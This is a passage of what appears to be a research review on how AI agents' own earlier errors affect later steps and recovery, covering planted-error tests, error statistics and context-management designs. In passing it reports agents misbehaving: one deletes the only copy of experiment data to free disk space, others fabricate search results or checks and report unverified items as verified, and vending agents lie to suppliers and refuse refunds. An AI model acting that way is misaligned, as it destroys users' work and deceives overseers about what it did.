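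Recognition of duplicates got worse late in the runs, even when Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind. There were 3 errors in 2,682 of these steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. The counts are small, and duplicates separated by 150 or 300 records could occur only late in a run. Still, the result is a reminder that performance can decline without self-conditioning.

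### Other tasks and newer reasoning models

In the DNA task of Amit and colleagues, each output letter depends on only one input letter, so a wrong letter doesn't make the next one harder to work out. Changing correct letters to wrong ones still lowered accuracy, and by more than correcting wrong letters raised it. The effect of length levelled off early, with about 95% of the drop associated with length occurring by letter 67. If accuracy keeps falling in a long answer, accumulated errors are therefore a more likely cause than length.

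In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models resist errors in their context. They gave 11 models mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions from other runs. In the prompt, they told the models to verify these solutions before solving the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

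| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The two strongest models lost only a few points, and on some other problem sets they lost nothing. The other models lost much more. Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the new solutions resembled the wrong draft more closely than solutions written without a draft did. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from one round to the next.

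This qualifies the finding that thinking prevents self-conditioning. Qwen3-32B belongs to the model family that was unaffected by a wholly wrong history in the running sum, yet here a single wrong draft lowered its score by more than 20 points. In the running sum, it had a new number to add each turn and didn't need to examine its earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues had it read a failed attempt at the same problem it had to solve, much as an agent does when it debugs its own program.

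The comparison does not hold length fixed, because the baseline has no draft. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so length alone can't explain the losses, but a correct draft also contains the answer. A wrong draft for an unrelated problem would be a better control.

### Errors that also change the world

It is harder to say how often self-conditioning ruins real agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run degenerated. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based game) and 33% in WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective. Because this analysis didn't change any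 histories, it can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

Planting errors in such tasks is complicated because an agent's mistakes also change files, databases or accounts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish two effects that a test can measure. Editing the history without changing anything else measures the effect of what the agent reads. To measure an error's full effect, the researcher has to start before the error and let one copy of the agent make it, with all its consequences. Gurram's test measures the full effect, since the wrong tool call actually ran.

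Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the first kind of test in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In their main task, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each empty square. They stored 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one with four different histories. They measured how many of the next two or three squares that needed work were correct at the end.

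| History | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the error | 50% |
| With a neutral note added | 51% |
| With a note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| Edited to show that the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The last history looks clean and contains the right value, but it led to worse results than the unedited one. The grid still held the wrong value, and the agent had less reason to check it. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss occurred on other squares. Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why. The two helpful-looking histories also differ in whether a user or the agent provides the value.

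In the running-sum task, a corrected history is a sound baseline because nothing outside the text can contradict it. In an agent task, a corrected history may misdescribe the world, since editing the history doesn't undo what the error changed there. To measure an error's full effect, the baseline should therefore be a run in which the error never happened.

The same group also varied the actual state of the environment while keeping the history fixed. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, they showed the agent a message that a database change had succeeded or failed, and independently applied or undid the change. When the change was missing, a false report of success reduced task success from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a true report of success raised task success from 38% to 49%. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the change.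 In tasks where the change had added a database entry, the model created a duplicate in about half of its runs.

Restoring a saved situation can itself introduce differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on the grid task, using a fixed program in place of the model and making tool calls fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. Restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 situations at the lower rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one, because the saved data did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all the copies matched the original. The copies had agreed with one another even before the fix, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

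Repairing a real error can be much harder than correcting a number. *SecondChance* (2026) tested 12 models from points just after an error in tool-use tasks. On two of its benchmarks, in cases where a successful repair was known to exist, the best model completed 54% of the repairs when it had a plan to follow, and six models completed fewer than 10%. Without a plan, nine models repaired nothing. In 30 runs examined more closely, the agent could still have fixed 14 errors at the end of the run. Nine others became impossible to repair as soon as the agent took the wrong action, like the immediate irreversible failures in the three-state model.

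### How planted errors can mislead

A planted error can contradict the model's visible reasoning. If a researcher changes only the final answer and leaves the correct reasoning in place, the test measures how the model handles a contradiction rather than how it responds to its own mistakes, and the model may learn from the history to distrust its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues tried writing faulty reasoning to match the wrong answers, and Gemma3 still showed self-conditioning. But the reasoning could go wrong in the lookup or the addition, and at different points, and they could not control all of these variations. Their main results therefore come from models that wrote no reasoning or whose earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

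The effect of a planted error also depends on who appears to have made it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same false claim in different parts of the input for mathematics problems. Qwen-72B accepted the claim in 83.3% of cases when it appeared as the model's own thought, but in 3.3% when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory store. A test of self-conditioning therefore has to plant errors where the agent's own output normally appears. Cheng and colleagues presented their planted errors as drafts to be verified, so the same errors might do more harm if they appeared as the agent's own earlier output.

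Random mistakes may be unlike the ones an agent makes, so some tests take them from real runs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes starting an agent with the first one or two steps of a recorded run, or with all but the last one or two. It uses successful and failed runs of the same task, so the difficulty is the same for both, and chooses tasks that agents complete between 20% and 80% of the time. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents in the damaged environment of a failed run, with that run's history. GPT-5 did comparatively badly on these tasks from a fresh start but much better when it had to recover. Letta (2025), the company behind the benchmark, attributes the difficulty to both the environment and the history, so a low score does not by itself indicate self-conditioning.

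Even a realistic planted error lacks the circumstances in which a natural one occurs, as Austin noted for the equalizer. An agent's natural errors tend to occur in hard parts of a task, where the next step is also likely to fail. Planting the same errors in an easy part isolates their effect but may underestimate how long a burst of natural errors lasts.

Removing an error can also bias the test. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call immediately after it fails. Deleting the failed call restores the exact context that led to it, so a model that always chooses its most likely output will make the same call again. Comparing histories with and without the failed call could therefore make the failure message look more useful than it is.

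In the running sum, a wrong total does not make the next addition harder, so any loss of accuracy must come from the model's reaction to its history. This helps measure self-conditioning, but it is also a limitation, because a coding agent that has written a faulty function faces new failures and a harder next step. If its success rate falls, the cause could be the harder work, self-conditioning or both.

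Such tasks also let an agent repair its mistake, and the scoring has to account for this. In the running sum, if a model notices that its total is 7 too high and subtracts the 7, the total changes by the wrong amount for that turn. A measure that checks only the change would count the correction as a new error.

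## Estimating recovery from records of real runs

Using records of real runs avoids the artificial errors and simple tasks of most planted-error tests. Researchers can estimate from them how often one error follows another and how often a run succeeds despite an error. It is much harder to tell from records alone whether the first error caused the second.

### Labelling steps and counting errors

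Someone first has to label each step as correct or wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels a step as wrong if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A later step may make up for it, so a run can contain an error and still succeed.

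Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one.

The rest is counting. Suppose a run of 12 steps has these labels, with 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one:

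0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0

The first mistake is at step 4. Eight correct steps have a step after them, and two of those next steps are wrong, so the error rate after a correct step is e = 2/8, or 25%. One of the three wrong steps comes just before another wrong step, so the error rate after a wrong step is s = 1/3. The mean burst length is 1/(1 − s) = 1.5 steps, which matches the record's two bursts, of two steps and one step.

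The researcher should add up the counts across runs before dividing, because a run without errors has no value of s. Steps in the same run also tend to resemble each other, so a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too small. It is better to resample whole runs.

The labelling rule affects the measured length of the bursts. Under Rahman and colleagues' rule, reading a file can't be an error. If an agent makes a wrong edit, reads two files and makes another wrong edit, the labels show two bursts of one step each, although the agent repaired nothing in between.

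### Error rates in 2,518 runs

Rahman and colleagues studied 1,851 runs of computer use (tasks in a Linux terminal), 565 of software engineering (fixing reported problems in code) and 102 of data analysis in biology. They classified 6,967 mistakes. The computer-use and software engineering runs came from existing collections and used agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are well behind current ones, so the rates may be too high for today's agents.

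The table combines their measurements with results from the two-state model, in which the chance of an error depends only on the previous step.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error rate after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Mean burst in the model | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Long-run share of wrong steps in the model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
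| Measured share of wrong steps | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs that solved the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

An error was 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one. The close match between the modelled and measured shares of wrong steps is not evidence for the model, because any long record with these two error rates must have nearly the modelled share, whatever produced the errors.

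Task recovery was much less common. Across all three domains, only 30.5% of runs with a first mistake went on to solve the task. About three quarters of the runs with a mistake came from computer use, so the overall rate is close to the computer-use rate and doesn't reflect the large difference between computer use and software engineering.

The classification suggests that the kinds of mistake that start a failure differ from those that continue it. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Language models sorted the mistakes into these types, and two of the models agreed fairly well on the broad categories.

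### Feedback from the environment

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in task recovery to the feedback agents get from their environment. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it, and a passing test then confirmed the repair. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback on whether a repair had worked.

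Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either domain. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed the mistake, and computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs if they noticed it and 16% if they didn't. In the pooled data, agents that noticed their mistake appear to recover less often, because most of them were computer-use agents, which rarely recovered. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed the mistake in about one run in seven.

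The explanation is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues did not vary the feedback, and the two domains also differ in other ways. For example, software runs with a mistake contained 2.8 wrong steps on average, while computer-use runs with a mistake contained 7.5. A direct test would be to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without test results.

Their figures also leave it unclear how serious the labelled mistakes in software were. The percentages imply that about 76% of software runs without a labelled mistake solved the task, compared with 72% of those with one, so a first mistake made little difference to the outcome. Feedback may have repaired nearly all the damage, or the labels may have missed many of the errors that mattered. In computer use, about half the runs without a labelled mistake succeeded, compared with 19% of those with one. Across all domains, the annotators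 could identify no single decisive mistake in 588 failed runs.

### Why short bursts can do lasting damage

A mean burst length of two steps can be consistent with an 81% failure rate after a first mistake, because burst length measures step recovery and an agent can take correct steps while the state is still damaged.

In one run in the collection, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it emptied the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of the data from a long-running experiment. It then finished the build. This appears in the labels as at most a short burst of errors, but later correct steps could not restore the data. The benchmark scored the run as solved because its check covered only the build.

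More often the damage is to the task itself. An agent may choose an approach that can't work and then carry it out competently. In about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was labeled correct, so an observer who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong.

The two-state model also poorly predicts details that it should get right if an error's influence ended with the next correct step. Computer-use runs averaged 31 steps. At an error rate of 5.3% per step, about 18% of runs of that length would contain no error, but the actual share was 55%. Runs vary in length, and short ones are more often free of errors, but the model predicts only 26% even for runs of 25 steps.

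The model also predicts too few errors after the first. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from this collection, failed computer-use runs averaged 35 steps, with the first mistake at about step 13. Over the remaining 21 or so steps, the model predicts about 3.4 further errors. If those averages hold for all computer-use runs with a mistake, the actual number was about 6.5.

So errors were concentrated in fewer runs than the model allows. One possible reason is that a mistake raises the risk of further mistakes for a long time, even after several correct steps. The other is that some runs were difficult from the start.

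### When difficulty looks like contagion

A mixture of easy and difficult runs can produce the same error rates even if no step affects another. Suppose that the error rate at every step is 1% in 90% of runs and 50% in the other 10%. The table covers 100,000 pairs of consecutive steps from runs of equal length.

| | First step wrong | Both steps wrong | First step correct | Only second step wrong |
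|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy runs | 900 | 9 | 89,100 | 891 |
| Difficult runs | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| All runs | 5,900 | 2,509 | 94,100 | 3,391 |

The error rate is 1% in easy runs and 50% in difficult runs, whether or not the previous step was wrong. In the pooled data, it is 42.5% after a wrong step (2,509 of 5,900) and 3.6% after a correct one (3,391 of 94,100). An error therefore looks nearly 12 times as likely after another error, about the same ratio as in Rahman and colleagues' data. This is because 85% of the errors come from difficult runs, so an error is a strong sign that the run is difficult.

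Rahman and colleagues write that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Their rates pool different tasks and models, so they don't establish this. The rates are compatible with strong self-conditioning, none, or something in between.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that the problem occurs in agent data. They studied programs that predict whether a run will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

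In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information about what the agent does during an attempt. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.5.

On a full benchmark, a score based only on difficulty reached 0.945 on the pooled measure. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind that measure were between runs that differed in task or model. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, predictors that used the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Prediction was better later in the run and with weaker agents.

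This is some evidence that an early mistake does not usually decide the outcome. If it did, the early part of a run should help to distinguish failures from successes on the same task. But the predictors may have failed to detect the mistakes, and they did not use step labels like those of Rahman and colleagues.

### Comparisons within a task or a run

The most useful records contain many attempts at the same task by the same agent. A researcher can calculate the two error rates separately for each task and then average the differences, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. This method requires a lot of labelling, and many tasks contribute little because the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In the three main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, only 22% to 28% of task-model combinations had both successful and failed runs.

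A result can even reverse depending on what the researcher holds fixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 runs in which failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent. When different agents were compared on the same task, the relationship was often the opposite.

Attempts at the same task can still differ in difficulty, because an agent may choose a harder approach in one attempt than in another. A comparison within each run deals with this. If a run of N steps has k errors in random order, the expected number of places where one error directly follows another is

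k(k − 1) / N

If a run has 30 steps and six errors fall among them at random, on average one error will come directly after another. If all six errors are in a row, five will. The researcher adds up the expected and actual counts over all runs, and a higher actual total shows that errors cluster within runs. A hard stretch of the task could still explain the clustering, so it helps to compare steps at the same stage of the work.

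This method can also miss real feedback. It would find no excess clustering in the urn model with f(x) = x, because that model's records look just like those of runs with different fixed error rates.

Running many copies of an agent from the same saved situation avoids both problems. Suppose an agent errs about a fifth of the time at a particular step. A researcher can restore the situation just before that step 100 times and let the agent continue each time. About 20 copies will make the mistake and 80 will not. Since they all started from the same point, only chance decided which copies made it. If those copies do worse later, the mistake is the likely cause. The agent also makes this mistake by itself, unlike a planted error, as in Austin's simulations of rare bursts.

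The test requires a fairly large number of copies. If the error rate at one later step is 30% in the 20 copies with the mistake and 10% in the 80 without it, the difference is a little less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Measuring several later steps and repeating the test in many situations would give a firmer result.

### What agents do with contrary evidence

Wang and colleagues studied why mistakes survive, which labels of right and wrong do not show. They traced how errors developed in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web searches or files. For each run, they identified the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the final failure.

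In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of the 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent had made something up, such as a search result or a check it never carried out. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two thirds of the run.

The first mistake does not always come early. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, the median first mistake in failed computer-use runs was at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. In failed software runs, the first mistake was at a median of step 14, and the median run had 23 steps. Wang and colleagues also used a different definition from Rahman and colleagues, counting a false assumption in a plan as the origin of a failure even if no agent had acted on it yet.

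In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but either never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

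An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong information or belief. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form.

We can learn little from these figures about how often agents recover in general, because the audit includes only failed runs and follows only faults that contributed to the failure. If an agent used contrary evidence to repair a fault completely, the audit would exclude that fault, so the absence of successful repairs is largely a result of how the runs and faults were selected. Rahman and colleagues' collection includes 343 runs that solved the task despite a mistake, and an audit of failures would leave out all of them.

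A language model, Claude, did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues do not report having human annotators check its labels. They compared its results with existing human labels of the decisive step in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them. The model placed the origin earlier than the human label in 37 runs, which is compatible with the different definitions, and later in 11. In most of those 11, the human label marked an error that the agents later repaired, though the run still failed for other reasons.

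The audit also found failures that did not come from an agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the work. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The existing labels attributed all 25 failures to an agent. Researchers should separate out the runs that the software ended before estimating recovery from such records.

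### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

Without step labels, a researcher can look at how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If errors are independent and any error is fatal, doubling the number of steps squares the probability of success. A steeper decline might indicate that earlier errors make later ones more likely.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report such a decline in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, divided into four groups by how long the tasks take a person, from under five minutes to more than two hours. With a standard harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the three longer groups, in order of length. For their comparison, they treated tasks in the second group as twice as long as the shortest and those in the third as four times as long.

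For example, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the third group, but it solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo should have solved 28.6% of the second group but solved 12.1%.

The full results do not support a general rule. In the third group, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts, including Mistral Nemo (12.1% against a predicted 8.2%). The group's average was 50.5%, against a predicted average of about 46%. In the second group, six of the ten did worse than predicted, one of them only marginally.

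The assumed lengths are also doubtful because the tasks are grouped by human working time, which is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of similar length needs 15 to 25. Each group also contains different tasks, so longer tasks may be harder at every step. The harness stopped a run once it had used 120,000 input tokens, which can make long tasks fail without any error. It also stopped a run when the agent repeated the same call three times within six steps, so for some runs we can't tell whether the agent would have escaped from the loop.

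Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep decline to a positive correlation between errors, but correlation alone would have the opposite effect. At a given average error rate, more runs are flawless when errors cluster together. The decline is faster only if the error rate rises during the run or the tasks get harder. They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. That looks more like an effect of harder tasks, since an agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate errors.

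Their measure of "meltdown" has a similar weakness. It is based on a rise in the variety of tools used within a window of five calls. At their threshold, any window with four different tools counts if the variety has risen. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, runs a command and writes a result could therefore be counted as melting down, while an agent stuck on a single tool would not be. This may be why two of the strongest models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13% on the longest tasks.

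### A year with a vending machine

The best-known examples of runs that fail come from a simulated vending business, in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered.

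According to The Decoder, the agent typically believes that an order has arrived when it hasn't, then gets stuck in a loop or gives up. As in the account-renaming run, later actions follow from a false belief. Petersson found no clear relationship between the failures and when the context window filled up, which suggests that lack of memory was not the main cause. But the runs do not show whether the agents' own earlier text kept the loops going, because nobody changed that text to see whether the loops would stop.

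Newer models do much better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harder version of its benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. The new version also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

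Results still vary widely among recent models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7, $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1. The problems it describes are mainly lies to suppliers and refused refunds rather than forgotten orders.

A lower balance doesn't always mean that a run collapsed, because an agent can also lose a lot of money through a persistent habit without getting stuck in a loop. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model suspected all year that it was in a test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for exam questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. The suspicion was partly correct, since the simulation does include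 dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. The report does not establish that the suspicion caused the small orders.

*MerchantBench*, which simulates an online shop, found slow failures of this kind in 48 year-long runs with eight models. Some agents gradually stopped acting, and others reinforced wrong assumptions through their memory. The best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

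Average balances can't show how often runs still derail, and the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard averages only five runs per model. Even if none of a model's five runs had derailed, its true derailment rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

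## Choosing what stays in the agent's context

A harness can remove some of the agent's history before each step to limit how long the agent goes on reading its own mistakes. But this can also remove instructions, test results and decisions that later steps need.

### Sliding windows

The mildest method is a sliding window, which keeps only the last n steps. After n correct steps in a row, the context no longer contains an error. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the model kept going for longer with shorter windows.

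Most tasks need more of their history than a running sum does. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) points out that nobody can reliably predict which observation will become critical ten steps later. The article describes lessons from building the Manus agent, whose tasks take about 50 tool calls on average.

A moving window can also cost more than it saves. Model providers store their computations for text they have processed, and they charge less when a new request begins with exactly the same text. In 2025, according to Ji, Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 per million input tokens for stored text and $3 for new text. A window that moves at every step changes the text near its start, so the provider must process nearly all of the window again. At those prices, reading a moving window of 10,000 tokens costs as much as reading 100,000 unchanged tokens. Dropping old steps in blocks, say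 every 20 steps, avoids most of this cost.

An error can stay in the agent's context after the step that introduced it has left the window, if the agent keeps restating it. In the account-renaming run, the agent's latest restatement of the false premise that it had asked Alex was never more than one step old, so even a two-step window would have kept the premise. An inherited error, such as a running total that is 7 too high, survives the same way.

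### Summaries

A summary replaces the old steps with a short account, usually written by a model. It can preserve an instruction from the first step that a window would drop, and it removes the wording of old mistakes, which the model might otherwise imitate. However, the summary may be false, and the agent can't check it against the deleted text. In the renaming run, the summary "asked Alex, waiting for a reply" would have replaced dozens of repetitive reports but kept the mistake.

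Ji proposes compressing only what the agent can look up again. The context can omit a web page if it includes the page's address, and a document if it includes the file path.

A summary doesn't have to reproduce the history, but it has to distinguish between situations that call for different actions. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, put a number on this for an agent that must either continue or restart. Let D be the change in the chance of success from restarting instead of continuing, given the full history. If the decision rests on a summary G instead, the loss in the chance of success is

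½ · (E|D| − E|E[D | G]|)

where E stands for an average. Suppose the summary is "the parser tests still fail" in two equally common situations. In one, the agent has edited the wrong file, and restarting would raise its chance of success by 40 percentage points. In the other, it is one correction away from success, and restarting would lower its chance by 20 points. The average size of D is 30 points, but the average of D is only 10, so the summary costs ½ · (30 − 10) = 10 points. Adding the name of the edited file would remove the loss.

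Some agents also carry summaries from one task to the next as general lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong lesson could return after it is deleted. The lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, and the record of those actions goes into memory. Even if the lesson is then deleted, a model that later reads the record can draw the same lesson again.

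One study compared several kinds of memory on three benchmarks with three models. Averaged over the nine combinations of benchmark and model, agents that stored only raw records of past runs solved 53.5% of new tasks. Agents that stored only lessons solved 49.0%, and agents that stored both solved 49.3%. The best design solved 59.9%. It kept the raw records, wrote new guidance for a task only when past results suggested that it would help, and discarded the guidance afterward. Some of that gain may come from choosing when to write guidance. The evidence that errors in earlier lessons cause errors in later ones is also only a correlation. Still, adding lessons to the raw records lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations.

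### A fresh context for each subtask

A harness can also divide the work into subtasks and start each one with an empty context. This removes old errors from the text without waiting for n correct steps. The blog post *autoregressive queens of failure* advises programmers to use a separate context for each task and to open a new one as soon as a coding agent misbehaves. In its example, an agent visits a news site, searches for party hats and reads an article about meerkats. If it is then asked for facts about meerkats, it may produce a news story about meerkats in party hats.

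A fresh context omits the reasons for earlier decisions, so the agent may reverse a sound one or repeat work. Errors can still enter through the instructions for the new subtask and files the agent has already changed.

Jain and Vedam compared fresh contexts with an ordinary setup on four hard programming tasks, with 20 attempts in each group. In the fresh-context group, the harness discarded the conversation after three malformed tool requests in a row and started a new one with the original task and a list of changed files. Malformed requests ended 18 attempts in the ordinary group and none in the fresh-context group. However, the fresh-context group solved no tasks, while the ordinary group solved one task once. The mean cost was 57% higher with fresh contexts.

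The fresh contexts may have failed to help partly because wrong edits stayed in the files. The tasks were also poorly suited to showing a benefit, because the same model had succeeded in only one of 40 earlier attempts at them.

Starting over within the same conversation is not enough for an agent to recover. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes tests in which models were pressured to accept a wrong answer and then given an ordinary conversational reset. After the pressure and the reset, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 80.4% of the questions that it answered correctly in a clean context.

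### Exact state in a program or file

Keeping the state of the task outside the context can remove the most history. A program records the facts that matter, such as a count or the latest test result, and inserts them before each step. The agent can then rely on this record instead of its own account of the past, much as precoding relies on the transmitter's exact record of what it sent. Serval's reminders of the true count worked this way.

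The Manus agent saves material to files and reads it back when needed. It also keeps rewriting a to-do list so that its goals stay near the end of the context. But if it ticks off an item it never finished, every later context will include the false tick.

Even a program's record may cover less than it appears to. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their test situations from 1,350 runs of the grid-filling task. The agent declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of them (37%) the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed saving. The tool had indeed saved the value, but nobody had checked that it was right. A state file should therefore record "saved" and "checked" separately.

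### The dispute over failed attempts

Developers disagree about whether a failed attempt should stay in the context when the agent tries again. Ji recommends leaving it in, because a model that sees a failed action and its error message becomes less likely to repeat the action. But Ji also warns that models imitate what is already in their context. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions, so the developers added small variations in wording and format.

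Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues for clearing the context. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and each later attempt, which reads the failed ones, succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang fitted this model to published results for a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had independently had a 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The fitted chance of success on a retry after failure, p₁, is only 11%, which Yang attributes to contamination of the context.

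This isn't good evidence, because a formula with one free value can always match one number. Tasks that an agent fails on the first attempt are also harder than average, so later attempts would succeed less often even with a clean context. In Yang's data, another agent, which started each attempt afresh, solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. The second figure would be 86.7% if the attempts were independent. Fitting the same formula to those results gives a p₁ of about 7%, although no attempt had earlier failures in its context.

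*Feedback That Backfires* reports a controlled comparison in which six small models chose among four tool calls, one of which had just failed. Including the failed call and its error message in the context raised the average probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgment replaced the error message, so the main cause was the text of the call itself.

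The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, then worked on 24 tasks under different ways of recording failures:

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keeps both and forbids repetition in the instructions | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
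| Deletes the call and the error message | 80% | 33% |
| Keeps both and blocks the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deletion led to the most repeated mistakes because it returned the model to the context it had before, though random sampling would weaken this effect. Repeating fewer mistakes didn't lead to more success, because the model also made many other mistakes.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 larger models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a failed call, the harness added a note with a description of the failure and an instruction to retry, change the call, or stop and inform the user. With the same note in a new message, removing the failed call lowered the share of correct next actions by 3.8 percentage points in the group of smaller models and 1.9 in the group of larger ones. Both drops were within the five-point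 margin the researchers had set for treating removal as equivalent to keeping the call.

An average over models can hide a severe failure, though. With seven models and three kinds of error, a model that always mishandled one kind would lower the average by only 4.8 points. Two Llama models failed almost this badly when the harness removed the failed call and attached the note to an earlier message. After errors that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% with the ordinary record and 100% when the harness kept the failed call and put the note after it.

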